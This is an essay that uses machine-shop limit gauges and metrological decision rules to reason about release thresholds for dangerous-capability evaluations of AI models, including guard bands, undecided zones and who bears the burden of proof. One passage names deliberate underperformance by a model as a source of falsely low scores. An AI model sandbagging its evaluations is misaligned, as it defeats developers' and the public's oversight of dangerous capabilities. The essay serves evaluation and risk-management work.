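# Go/no-go limit gauges as a model for release thresholds on dangerous-capability evaluations

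## What a limit gauge decides, and what a capability threshold decides

A limit gauge is a tool of fixed size that shows whether a machined part is within a permitted limit, without measuring its size. Machine shops use limit gauges on shafts, holes and other parts that have to fit parts made elsewhere. An inspector tries the part against the gauge and accepts or rejects it based only on whether they fit together.

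Companies that build AI models now make a similar decision. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. They compare the result with a level of ability they fixed in advance, which their policies usually call a capability threshold. A company can release the model with ordinary precautions if it is below the threshold, but has committed to adding safeguards or waiting if it is above. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this use of thresholds as the current best practice among leading developers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

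The tests are noisy, though, and some results land close to the threshold. Metrology, the science of measurement, has established rules for close results. Much of the gauge-maker's practice carries over to AI, but the gauge's second gap, the "no-go" gap, does not, or at least not in the way its name suggests.

### The two gaps

A steel shaft, nominally 25 mm thick, has to turn inside a bearing. The designer permits any diameter from 24.979 to 25.000 mm. Those two figures are the tolerance limits, the smallest and largest permitted true values, and the 21 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) between them are the tolerance band. The band's width comes from a table in ISO 1938-1, the international standard for plain limit gauges, as adopted by the Saudi standards body (SASO, 2019). The table gives 21 micrometres for parts between 18 and 30 mm at a grade of precision called IT7.

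The inspector checks this shaft with a gap gauge, also called a snap gauge, which is typically a C-shaped piece of hard steel with two gaps. A good shaft must enter the GO gap, which is 25.000 mm wide, but not the NO GO gap, which is 24.979 mm wide. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Gauging Practice for Plain Workpieces* (1971) allows both gaps to be on the same side of the gauge, so that the inspector can check the shaft against each in turn with one push.

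A shaft of 24.990 mm enters the GO gap with 10 micrometres to spare and stops at the NO GO gap, because it is 11 micrometres too thick to go in. It passes. A shaft of 25.005 mm does not enter the GO gap at all, so it is oversized and the inspector rejects it. A shaft of 24.970 mm slides through the GO gap and then into the NO GO gap as well, so it is undersized and fails too. (Real gaps differ slightly from these figures, since gauge makers have to allow for wear and for errors in the gauge itself.)

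SASO states that gauging gives only one of two answers, not a measurement result. The inspector learns that the 25.005 mm shaft is too thick but not by how much, so the machinist doesn't find out how far to move the cutting tool. But the check is quick and cheap, and it needs no arithmetic.

The result also depends on how the inspector carries out the check. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards' method, the shaft lies horizontally and the GO gap must pass over it under the gauge's own weight or a force marked on the gauge. The inspector repeats this at four or more positions around and along the shaft. This can still miss a slight bend, which may keep a shaft that is 24.990 mm thick everywhere from going into a straight hole. W. Taylor gave the solution in 1905, which is to check the GO limit with a full ring as long as the stretch of shaft that will sit in the hole, and the NO GO limit between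 two opposite points at a time. Rings are often inconvenient, so the Indian standard allows a GO gap instead where the manufacturing process is known to produce shafts that are round and straight enough.

### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice from an industry group of AI developers, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research done without people.

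The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how good its model is at breaking into computers. Its testers set up 100 practice machines, each with a deliberate flaw and a short secret code hidden behind it. The model gets a command line, some standard tools and several tries at each machine, and a script checks whether it has produced the code. At one point per code, the model scores 66. Professional security testers had earlier averaged 70 on the same machines, and the developer had chosen that score to represent its capability limit, the level of ability above which it would not release a model without added safeguards.

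Much of the work goes into elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model trained to decline harmful requests might score 10 on the practice machines only because it declined. That score would be weak evidence of its ability, and an outsider might later persuade it to comply. Developers therefore often keep a version with fewer refusals for testing.

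Exercises like this one are common, but Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they capture only limited aspects of a real attack. It describes three kinds of assessment. The least intensive compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts think an attacker must have to cause serious harm. In a threat simulation, people or the model work through a substantial part of an attack in a safe setting, often with a control group that has no access to the model.

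Taylor's bent shaft illustrates the difference between a bottleneck test and a threat simulation. A bottleneck test resembles the gap gauge because it checks one place, and a model can score below the limit there and still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. A threat simulation is closer to the ring gauge, which checks the whole shaft at once. Like the ring, it is awkward to use, and the Forum doubts that developers could feasibly run one for every model.

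### From a score to a release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the step from result to action an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the developer responds in a stated way. In practice, the developer releases the model, releases it with added safeguards, or holds it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and, above it, Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed release if either the model's abilities were far enough below the threshold, or they had passed it and the stronger safeguards were in place.

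OpenAI's Astra model went through most of this in a month. On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, and it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 further evidence had convinced the company that Astra was over the threshold, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model with those protections two days later.

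### How far the two line up

| In the workshop | At the AI developer |
|---|---|
| Part (the shaft) | Model |
| Size (its diameter) | Capability (its skill at a dangerous task) |
| Gauge | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Tolerance limit (25.000 mm) | Capability limit |
| Accept or reject | Release, release with safeguards, or hold |

The gauge row needs a qualification, because a capability evaluation usually measures something and a gap gauge does not. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, lists measuring the property as the first of three operations in a conformity check, followed by comparing the result with the requirement and deciding what to do. A capability evaluation usually yields a score, which becomes a yes-or-no answer only when the developer sets a threshold, here 70. This makes the practice machines more like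 a micrometer, which gives a reading in millimetres. It also helps the developer, who can see that 66 is close to 70 and 20 is not, whereas an inspector with a gap gauge gets the same answer for a shaft that barely passes and one in the middle of the band.

The comparison in the size row is weaker. The OIML guide applies to an item with a single measurable property, defined well enough to have essentially one true value. The diameter of a steel shaft at a fixed temperature is close enough to that. A model's skill at breaking into computers depends on its tools, the number of tries and the prompter's ingenuity, so "true capability" has a meaning only once the developer has specified the conditions.

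A limit gauge result also carries more authority than a capability test score. When a drawing specifies a shaft between two sizes, SASO treats inspection by limit gauge as authoritative for acceptance, so the fit determines whether the shaft is accepted. A capability test score is one piece of evidence among several. For example, OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on both benchmarks and expert assessments.

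### One limit, and two kinds of band

The largest mismatch is that a shaft can fail by being too large or too small, while a model can fail under these policies only by being too capable. (A developer might shelve a weak model because nobody would pay for it, but that is a different decision.) The OIML guide covers requirements with one limit as well as two, and one of its examples is much closer to dangerous capability than the shaft is. In that example, a regulation allows at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of industrial waste water. The concentration cannot go below zero, but water cannot fail the requirement by containing too little mercury.

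Only the GO half of a gap gauge has a counterpart in capability testing. The GO gap checks that a shaft is no thicker than the largest permitted size, just as a capability test checks that a model is no more capable than the developer permits. The NO GO gap catches shafts that are too thin, and it has no counterpart because no model is too unskilled at making weapons to be released.

A gap gauge accepts shafts between its two sizes. The 24.990 mm shaft passes because it lies between 24.979 and 25.000 mm. Calling a low score GO, a high score NO GO, and everything between them a cautious middle does not match how the gauge works, because a model that scores between the two marks is one that nobody can yet classify.

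The word "band" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. The tolerance band is the range of true values the designer accepts. A guard band is the distance between a tolerance limit and its acceptance limit, the measured value at which the decision changes, and it exists only because measurements have errors. Suppose the inspector replaces the gauge with a micrometer whose reading may be off by 2 micrometres. To be safe, the inspector might accept only readings from 24.981 to 24.998 mm, which leaves a guard band of 2 micrometres just inside each end of the 21-micrometre tolerance band. With a perfect micrometer, the inspector would need no guard bands, but the tolerance band would still be 21 micrometres wide.

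The permitted range of capability runs from no ability up to the capability limit, so two limits on the score make sense only if one sits below that capability limit and the other above it. On the 100 practice machines, the capability limit is 70. Suppose a score could easily be off by 8 points. The developer might accept a model that scores 62 or below, reject one that scores 78 or above, and treat anything between as undecided. The model that scored 66 would pass under a single threshold of 70, but under the two limits it is undecided, and the developer has to do something else, such as test again. A more accurate test would narrow the undecided band, and a perfect one would eliminate it.

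OIML illustrates the same situation with two results near an upper limit, each drawn as a range that contains the true value with 95% probability. One range lies wholly below the limit, so the item conforms with a probability of at least 95%. The other straddles the limit and is labelled "Conformity cannot be decided". That label is slightly too strong. As the guide notes, anyone who knows the full spread of likely values can always calculate the probability of conformity. The developer with a score of 66 may well think the model is probably under the limit. "Undecided" means that the developer settled beforehand that "probably" would not be enough. The decision rule is the document that sets this standard, by fixing in advance how an uncertain result becomes a verdict.

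OpenAI's August announcement about Astra was one result of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers reported early warning alerts for new models or could not rule out that further testing would put those models over a threshold.

### Passing a bad one and failing a good one

Any rule that turns uncertain results into pass/fail verdicts will sometimes be wrong. False acceptance means passing an item whose true value is outside the limit, such as a 25.003 mm shaft that fits through a worn GO gap and later jams in the bearing. False rejection means failing an item whose true value is inside the limit, such as a sound 24.999 mm shaft that is scrapped. Metrologists call the probability of false acceptance the consumer's risk and the probability of false rejection the producer's risk, after the party that usually bears the loss.

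False acceptance of a model means releasing it without added safeguards when its true capability is above the limit. False rejection means holding or restricting a model whose true capability is below the limit. Writers on AI often use alarm terms instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), discussing the thresholds that should trigger an outside audit, calls a needless audit a false positive and a dangerous system that escapes proper scrutiny a false negative. These correspond closely to false rejection and false acceptance, respectively.

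A GO gap is biased towards caution because a shaft needs some clearance to enter it. As SASO explains, a shaft that enters is therefore unlikely to be over the limit unless the gauge has worn. Capability tests lack this bias and may well have the opposite one. Poor prompting, missing tools, refusals and deliberate underperformance by the model all lower the score, which makes false acceptance more likely. Some errors raise the score, such as test answers leaking into the training data.

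The two mistakes also differ in their consequences. Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lean towards sending too many models for further testing, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. This is harder to accept when a false rejection delays a launch than when it only leads to another test, because the delay hurts the developer, while most of the harm from a false acceptance falls on people outside the company. A buyer of shafts, who is also harmed by false acceptances, can bring its own gauges or use the manufacturer's after checking that they are accurate, and SASO sets out procedures for both. Outside checks on Astra instead depended on OpenAI, which said it would work with government agencies and with safety organizations that it selected.

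## How gauge makers allow for error in the gauge

The gaps in the shaft example were exactly 25.000 and 24.979 mm wide, but nobody can make a gap gauge that exact. Its maker can only promise that each gap lies within some range. To check a gap by the method that the Bureau of Indian Standards describes, the checker greases a steel disk of known diameter, wipes it, and sees whether the gap passes over it under the gauge's own weight. The disk's diameter has some error too. For a 25 mm shaft with a tolerance band of 21 micrometres, the Bureau allows the gauge maker a range of 4 micrometres and the disk maker a range of 1.5 micrometres.

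Heat also causes error. A 25 mm steel shaft grows by about 0.3 micrometres for each degree, so a shaft that comes off the lathe ten degrees warmer than the gauge is about 3 micrometres thicker than it would be at the gauge's temperature. ISO (1971), the international standards body's original recommendation on limit gauges, advises makers to insulate gauges from the warmth of the user's hand.

### The four allowances

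ISO 1938-1 deals with these errors through four allowances. The values below are those in SASO's text of the 2015 edition.

The maker must keep the size of a new gap within a range called the gauge tolerance, H. For a gap gauge that checks an IT7 shaft of this diameter, H is 4 micrometres, so the gap may be up to 2 micrometres wider or narrower than intended.

The offset, z, allows for wear. A GO gap rubs against every good shaft it passes over and slowly widens. If it started at 25.000 mm, it would soon let oversized shafts through, so the standard centres a new GO gap 3 micrometres inside the tolerance band, at 24.997 mm. The NO GO gap has no such offset. It wears less because good shafts don't enter it, and any wear makes it stricter, because shafts that enter are rejected and a wider gap lets in more of the thin ones.

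The permitted wear, y, lets an inspector keep using the GO gap until it has worn 3 micrometres past the limit. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains that this margin gives gauges a reasonable life, and that the standard's drafters kept it small to reduce the risk of accepting oversized parts. Only the tighter grades, IT6 to IT8, have it. A 25 mm shaft with a looser band of 52 micrometres gets an offset of 9 micrometres and no margin past the limit, since there is room for the wear inside the band. The drafters thought they might drop the margin once cheap, hard-wearing gauges appeared. In 1971 ISO introduced a version without it, which a designer requests by writing N after the grade number, but the margin was still the default in the 2015 edition.

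The safety allowance, α, is the only one of the four allowances that the standard justifies by measurement uncertainty, which makes it the closest to a guard band. The offset has much the same effect while a gauge is new, but its purpose is to leave room for wear. α is zero for sizes up to 180 mm, so it doesn't affect the 25 mm shaft. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a 270 mm shaft, for which y is 7 micrometres and α is 4. The GO gap may then wear only 3 micrometres past the limit instead of 7, and the NO GO gap moves 4 micrometres into the tolerance band.

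For the 25 mm shaft, the permitted sizes of the gaps are:

- New GO gap: 25.000 − z ± H/2, or 24.995 to 24.999 mm.
- Worn GO gap: at most 25.000 + y − α, or 25.003 mm.
- NO GO gap: 24.979 + α ± H/2, or 24.977 to 24.981 mm.

### Which shafts pass

Every gauge in the table below meets the standard. The accepted range ignores the small clearance that a shaft needs to enter a gap.

| Gauge | GO gap (mm) | NO GO gap (mm) | Width of accepted range (micrometres) |
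|---|---|---|---|
| New, strictest | 24.995 | 24.981 | 14 |
| New, both gaps mid-range | 24.997 | 24.979 | 18 |
| GO gap fully worn, most lenient | 25.003 | 24.977 | 26 |

The strictest gauge uses up a third of the tolerance band, 7 of its 21 micrometres. It rejects good shafts between 24.995 and 25.000 mm because they are too thick for its GO gap, and those between 24.979 and 24.981 mm because they fit into its NO GO gap. A workshop whose shafts were spread evenly across the band would lose a third of them. Machinists aim for the middle, so they lose fewer, but they are in effect working to a band of 14 micrometres, and tighter work costs more. ISO listed this as a drawback of limit gauges in 1971.

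The most lenient gauge accepts some shafts that are too thick and some that are too thin. Wear lets through shafts up to 3 micrometres too thick. Shafts up to 2 micrometres too thin can pass even when the gauge is new, because the standard centres the NO GO gap on the limit. For example, a shaft of 24.978 mm is undersized, but it passes because it will not enter a NO GO gap of 24.977 mm.

Two gauges can therefore give different results for the same shaft even when neither is defective. A shaft of 24.998 mm does not fit a new GO gap of 24.997 mm but does fit one that has worn to 25.001 mm. SASO notes that the result from the gauge closest to the limit is the most correct, which here means accepting the shaft. To keep these disputes rare, it recommends that machinists use new GO gauges and that the inspection department and the customer use gauges near the end of their permitted wear. A shaft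 that passes the machinist's tighter gauge will then almost certainly pass the looser ones later.

This works because everyone involved wants to avoid arguments over a micrometre or two, and it gives the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt. It would be a poor model for outside testing of AI because the outside evaluator would get the more lenient test. An evaluator who is there to catch what the developer missed should have the stricter one.

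### A stricter British rule

The British standard BS 969, *Specification for limits and tolerances on plain limit gauges* (BSI, 2008), does not allow the overshoot. It covers simple gauges that have no other specified limits, and it sets their tolerances so that the size of any part a gauge accepts is within the part's limits. GO gauges still get a wear allowance, but it has to end at the part's limit. For the 25 mm shaft, the inspector would have to retire the GO gap by the time it wore to 25.000 mm, and the maker could not make the NO GO gap narrower than 24.979 mm.

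BS 969 has its own table of gauge tolerances, but for a rough estimate, suppose the maker kept ISO's 4 micrometres. The NO GO gap would move up to between 24.979 and 24.983 mm, and a new GO gap could stay between 24.995 and 24.999 mm. The strictest gauge would then accept 12 micrometres of the band instead of 14. The effect on gauge life would be larger. A GO gap that starts at 24.997 mm would last about half as long, because it could wear by only 3 micrometres instead of 6.

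Whether that is worth paying depends on what happens when a bad part gets through. A shaft 2 micrometres too thick may run tight in its bearing, and a factory that checks thousands of shafts a day saves real money on gauges. ISO's overshoot is a sensible bargain there. Passing a model that is above its capability limit could lead to severe harm, so BS 969 is the better pattern for capability tests: put the acceptance limit where even an unlucky test result will not pass a model above the capability limit, and accept that some harmless models will fail. (No test of a model can promise this as firmly as BS 969 does, since nobody can bound a test's errors as tightly as a gauge maker can bound the width of a gap.)

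One standards dealer lists BS 969 as current, and another lists it as superseded by the British edition of ISO 1938-1.

### Taylor's principle

These allowances don't help if the gauge is the wrong shape. Under Taylor's principle, the GO gauge checks the full form of the part at once, and the NO GO gauge checks each dimension separately. The principle began with screws. On September 30, 1905, the English engineer William Taylor filed a patent on checking them with gauges. Engineers later extended the idea to other kinds of fit, including those of plain shafts and holes, according to *Limit gauges for checking smooth parts* (Théron, 1996).

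The bent shaft described earlier shows why the GO gauge needs the full form. If the shaft is 24.990 mm thick everywhere but bows by 15 micrometres along its length, the narrowest straight tube that could hold it is 25.005 mm wide. A full-length GO ring of 25.000 mm would stop it, but a GO gap would not. A GO gap also misses some errors of roundness. A shaft whose cross-section has three slight lobes can have the same width in every direction and still need a hole larger than that width.

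An oval shaft shows why the NO GO gauge must not have the full form. Suppose the shaft measures 24.990 mm across one way and 24.970 mm across the other, which is 9 micrometres too thin. An inspector who used a ring for both checks would pass it, because the 25.000 mm GO ring slides on and the shaft's wide direction blocks the 24.979 mm NO GO ring. A NO GO gap gauge placed across the thin direction slips over, showing that the shaft is too thin there.

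But the gap catches a thin shaft only if the inspector tries it across the thin direction. If the inspector tried it only twice, at right angles, and happened to pick the two diagonals, the shaft would measure about 24.980 mm both times and pass. Four tries evenly spaced around the shaft would catch the fault wherever the inspector started. Wide jaws can also miss a thin section, because on a shaft shaped like an hourglass they rest on the thicker ends and never reach the waist. SASO names this dependence on shape as a weakness of NO GO gauging.

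The asymmetry arises because a shaft fits its hole only if its whole surface clears the hole at the same time, but a single thin spot makes it too thin.

Capability tests can go wrong in both of these ways. Suppose testers score a model on five steps of a cyberattack, and it gets 90 on one step and 40 on each of the others. Its average is 50, below a limit of 70. If an attacker needs help with only that one step, the average hides the danger as the NO GO ring hid the thin direction, and the testers should have compared each score with the limit separately. If the attack needs all five steps together, separate scores can mislead in the other direction, because a model with unremarkable scores on each step may still be able to chain them. So the developer has to decide which kind of danger the limit is meant to catch before choosing the test.

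The Bureau of Indian Standards' *ISO System of Limits and Fits* (1993) explains that on drawings which follow a newer convention, ISO 8015, a size tolerance controls only the distances between opposite points, not straightness or roundness. A designer who needs the shaft to fit a hole has to add a symbol for the envelope requirement, which means that no part of the shaft may extend outside a perfect cylinder of the largest permitted size. Without the symbol, the bent shaft of 24.990 mm meets its drawing.

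ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2026), the second edition of the gauge standard ISO 1938-1, replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and follows Taylor's principle more closely. The final draft requires a GO ring to be at least as long as the part of the shaft it checks whenever the envelope requirement applies, unless the user and the manufacturer agree otherwise. The same rule applies to several other full-form gauges. The 2015 edition included this only as a note, and only for plug gauges, which check holes. The new rule does not cover gap gauges.

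The draft's other changes are smaller. It revises the definitions of a limit gauge and of the upper and lower limits of size, and it adds ring, notch and gap gauges to an annex on uncertainty. It also notes that the owner of an adjustable GO gauge can reset it whenever wear brings it to the limit, so that it never wears past that limit. The four allowances and their formulas stay the same.

### What a gauge gives up for speed

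A gauge gives a quick verdict but doesn't show how close a shaft came to the limit, and that matters most when parts are drifting. As a cutting tool wears, it removes a little less metal, and the shafts get thicker. Suppose shafts made at nine, ten and eleven o'clock measure 24.985, 24.989 and 24.993 mm. A machinist with a micrometer sees them growing by 4 micrometres an hour and adjusts the tool before noon, while one with a gap gauge sees only that all three passed and doesn't discover the wear until shafts start to fail. In 1971 ISO listed this early warning as an advantage of measuring instruments over gauges. A developer whose successive models score 50, 58 and 66 against a limit of 70 gets the same warning, but would lose it by recording only that each model passed.

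According to ISO, a second advantage of instruments is that they don't reduce the tolerance left for the part. That is true only if the inspector leaves no guard band. The inspector whose micrometer could be off by 2 micrometres gave up 4 of the 21 micrometres of tolerance as a guard band, which is slightly more than a typical new gauge uses up but less than the strictest one does.

Inspectors also can't easily estimate how likely a gauge is to give a wrong verdict. A laboratory can measure the gauge's gap very accurately, but whether a particular shaft enters it depends on the shaft's shape, the force and the person holding the gauge. SASO concedes that the resulting uncertainty is difficult to work out economically. ISO 14253-1, the general standard on decision rules, bases decisions on a measured value and its uncertainty. An inspector can use it to decide whether a gauge is fit for use,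 but not to judge a shaft checked only with the gauge, because that check produces no measured value.

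## Choosing a decision rule when the measurement is uncertain

An inspector who measures a shaft with a micrometer has to choose how close to the limit a reading may come before rejecting the shaft. With a gap gauge, the gauge maker has already made that choice by building allowances into the gaps.

The main guide to choosing a decision rule is JCGM 106, written jointly by eight international bodies. It expresses the likely error in a reading as a standard uncertainty, u, which is the standard deviation of the true values that could have produced that reading. If those values follow a normal distribution, the true value is within one u of the reading about 68% of the time and within two u about 95% of the time. Laboratories usually report the wider figure, U = 2u. If the micrometer's possible error of 2 micrometres is its U, its u is 1 micrometre.

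### Accepting everything up to the limit

Under simple acceptance, the acceptance limit equals the tolerance limit. A shaft that reads 24.9995 mm passes and one that reads 25.0005 mm fails. This rule is also called shared risk, because the buyer and the seller both put up with some wrong decisions.

They normally also agree on a maximum measurement uncertainty. Under a rule OIML takes from legal metrology, an inspector verifying a measuring instrument may use simple acceptance only if U is at most a third of the instrument's largest permitted error.

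UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the UK's accreditation body for laboratories, shows what goes wrong without such a cap. Suppose a part may be up to 1 unit from its target, and it measures 0.5 units away. It passes no matter which instrument the laboratory used. If the standard uncertainty u is 0.1, the part is almost certainly within tolerance. The probability that it is within tolerance falls to 37% if u is 2, and to 8% if u is 10. A customer who sees only the word "pass" can't tell these cases apart, so UKAS does not let accredited laboratories ignore uncertainty, even at the customer's request.

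A cap on measurement uncertainty leaves fewer items in doubt, but it doesn't make the result any more certain for an item exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 25.000 mm, a shaft is exactly that thick, and the micrometer reads high as often as it reads low. Half the readings will fall on each side of the limit, so the shaft will pass half the time. A better micrometer brings the readings closer together but doesn't change that split.

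Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved this for a rule that factories use to approve suppliers. The rule relies on a process capability index, which has nothing to do with the capabilities of AI models. The index is the distance from the average part to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations of the parts. Customers often ask for at least 1.33, which puts the average part four standard deviations inside the limit. The supplier estimates the index from a sample, typically of 20 to 50 parts. If the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval tends to one half as the sample grows. (The proof leaves out processes centred exactly between their two limits.)

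A larger sample narrows the zone in which verdicts are unreliable. The zone's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the width takes four times as many parts. With 32 parts, a process whose true index is within 0.05 of the threshold gets the wrong verdict more than 30% of the time.

Jiang and Yang also checked how often real parts come this close. They took 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each with 32 measurements, and resampled each set 5,000 times to see whether the verdict would change. The verdict almost never changed for more than half of the dimensions, but for about 8% it changed in more than a fifth of the resamples.

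### Moving the limit inward

Guarded acceptance makes it harder for a bad item to pass. For an upper tolerance limit T, the acceptance limit is

A = T − k u

where k sets the degree of caution and k u is the width of the guard band. UKAS lists the values of k for normally distributed errors:

| Highest tolerated risk of false acceptance | k |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.282 |
| 5% | 1.645 |
| 2.3% | 2.000 |
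| 1% | 2.326 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 |

UKAS applies the formula to a garden shredder that takes branches up to 50 mm thick. The owner measures branches with a calliper whose u is 5 mm, and will tolerate a 10% risk of feeding in an oversized one. So k is 1.28, and the acceptance limit is 50 − 1.28 × 5 = 43.6 mm. If the owner would tolerate only a 5% risk, the limit would be 41.8 mm. With a calliper whose u is 1 mm, the limit for a 10% risk would be 48.7 mm.

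ISO 14253-1 sets decision rules for inspecting workpieces and measuring equipment by measurement. When OIML described it in 2012, its default guard band was 2u, which holds the risk to 2.3%.

A figure such as 5% can mean two things here. If a branch is exactly 50 mm thick, the calliper has a 5% chance of reading 41.8 mm or less, and this depends only on the calliper. If the calliper reads exactly 41.8 mm, the chance that the branch is over 50 mm thick is also 5%, but only if the owner knew nothing about the branch before measuring it. Prior knowledge can change the second figure a lot, as the factory examples below show.

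### Moving the limit outward

Guarded rejection is for cases where failing a good item is worse than passing a bad one. It sets the acceptance limit above the tolerance limit, at A = T + k u, so that an item fails only when it is very likely to exceed the tolerance limit.

OIML gives the example of a 100 km/h speed limit enforced with a police radar whose standard uncertainty, u, is 2% of the reading. The police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. This requires a coverage factor, k, of 3.09, which puts the ticket threshold at about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 104 km/h was probably speeding but gets no ticket.

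Another OIML example concerns nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to make animals grow. Some animals produce it naturally, so the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre instead of zero. The laboratory wants to be 95% sure before it calls a sample suspect. It estimates a standard deviation of 0.20 from ten test samples. Ten is too few for a precise estimate, so the laboratory uses a k of 1.83 instead of 1.645. Samples at or above 2.37 are suspect and go for a confirming test.

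The assumed shape of the errors can also change the decision. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), a guide for chemical laboratories, uses guard bands in both directions, for "correct acceptance" and "correct rejection". In one of its correct-rejection cases, a sample measured 3.3 nanograms per gram and complied because the acceptance limit was 3.6. If the laboratory had assumed normally distributed errors, the acceptance limit would have been 3.2 and the sample would have failed.

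### Who has to prove what

UKAS also works through the speeding example, but treats "this driver was speeding" as the claim to accept, with 100 km/h as its lower limit. Applying guarded acceptance to that claim again gives 107 km/h. Guarded rejection is therefore the same rule as guarded acceptance, applied to the opposite claim, and the direction in which to move the limit depends on who is claiming what.

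ISO 14253-1 counts the uncertainty against whoever makes the claim. A seller who says that a shaft conforms must show that it is inside the limit by at least the guard band, and a buyer who says that it does not conform must show that it is outside by at least as much. With an upper limit of 25.000 mm and a guard band of 2 micrometres, the seller needs a reading of 24.998 mm or less, and the buyer needs one of 25.002 mm or more. If the shaft measures 24.999 mm, the seller can't certify it, but a buyer who has already taken delivery can't send it back.

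When a measurement is uncertain, regulators often give the regulated party the benefit of the doubt. *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories* (Čop, 2023) cites the European rule for pesticide residues in food, under which inspectors treat food as over the limit only when the reading exceeds the limit by more than the measurement uncertainty, U.

The same choice arises with AI models. On the practice machines described earlier, the capability limit was 70 and a score could easily be off by 8. If the developer has to show that its model is below the limit, it can't release a model that scores 74 without added safeguards, but it can if a regulator has to show that the model is above the limit. The burden should fall on the developer, which has the model and can run more tests. Drivers get the benefit of the doubt because punishing an innocent person is a far more serious wrong than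 delaying a product.

*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, assigns the risk of a wrong verdict to the customer because the customer specifies the rule. That is fair when the customer also suffers the consequences, but a developer that writes its own release rule mostly does not suffer them.

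ILAC also describes how anti-doping laboratories all use the same guard band, so that an athlete's result doesn't depend on differences between laboratories' guard bands. Each laboratory raises the limit by 1.645 times the largest uncertainty the rules permit, even if its own uncertainty is smaller.

### Leaving some results undecided

A rule with only two verdicts must either accept or reject doubtful items. Guarded acceptance rejects them, so "reject" means only that the item has not been shown to conform. For example, a branch measured at 48 mm fails the shredder owner's test, although it is more likely than not to fit.

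ILAC describes a rule with four verdicts. An item passes if its reading is below T by more than the guard band and fails if its reading is above T by more than the guard band. If the reading is closer to T, the item gets a conditional pass below T and a conditional fail above it. The table shows each rule applied to the shredder, with a guard band of 6.4 mm. The probabilities assume that the owner knows nothing about a branch except its reading.

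| Reading | Chance the branch is over 50 mm | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance | Guarded rejection | ILAC's four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 mm | 5% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Pass |
| 48 mm | 34% | Accept | Reject | Accept | Conditional pass |
| 53 mm | 73% | Reject | Reject | Accept | Conditional fail |
| 58 mm | 95% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Fail |

Someone who picked the rule after seeing a reading of 48 mm could get whichever verdict they wanted. ILAC therefore expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone measures.

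The undecided band doesn't have to be centred on the limit. In a UKAS example, a diode's breakdown voltage must be −5.40 volts or lower. The tester accepts a diode that is at least 95% likely to conform, rejects one that is 90% likely or less, and sets the rest aside as undetermined. A diode measured at −5.47 volts, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 volts, is 1.4 standard uncertainties inside the limit. That makes it 92% likely to conform, so it is undetermined.

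This band is only about 0.02 volts wide, and all of it lies on the permitted side of the limit. Few diodes fall in it, but the tester throws away some that are nearly 90% likely to be good. That may be sensible for a part that costs pennies. With ILAC's rule and a guard band of U, the band would extend 0.1 volts on each side of the limit, and the tester would have to deal with many more diodes.

A third verdict is useful only if it leads to some action. In another of UKAS's examples, a pressure reading of up to 120 kilopascals passes, one above 130 fails, and anything in between requires a retest. A "conditional pass" with no condition attached has the same effect as simple acceptance.

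### One item, or everything that comes through

The shredder's owner wanted at most one in ten of the branches fed in to be oversized, but the 43.6 mm limit doesn't guarantee that. If every branch in the heap is 51 mm thick, about 7% will read 43.6 mm or less because of measurement error, and every branch that goes into the shredder will be oversized. If the heap is all thin hedge clippings, no oversized branches will go in.

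Metrologists therefore distinguish two kinds of risk. The specific risk concerns one item that the inspector has already measured. If an item reads y, and the inspector accepts it knowing nothing else about it, the probability that it is really over the limit is

1 − Φ((T − y)/u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean.

The global risk is an average over all the items that come through. To calculate it, the inspector also needs to know how the true values are distributed before testing, which OIML writes as g₀. The global consumer's risk is then

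R = ∫ g₀(x) Φ((A − x)/u) dx, taken over all x above T.

For each true value x over the limit, the formula multiplies how common that value is by the chance that it will be measured as low enough to pass. A factory usually finds g₀ by measuring a large sample of its output with a much more accurate instrument, and it has to assume that the process will stay the same.

OIML works this out for ball bearings, which must wobble by less than 2 micrometres. In the factory's sample, the average wobble is 1 micrometre and the standard deviation is 0.5. About 4.2% of the bearings are over the limit. The everyday test has a u of 0.25 micrometres, and the factory wants at most 0.1% of its bearings to be over the limit but sold as good. This requires an acceptance limit of about 1.7 micrometres, or a k of only 1.3. If nothing else were known about a bearing that measured exactly at the acceptance limit,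 the risk of its being over the 2-micrometre limit would be nearly 10%. The average risk across all bearings is about a hundred times lower because most of them are well below the limit.

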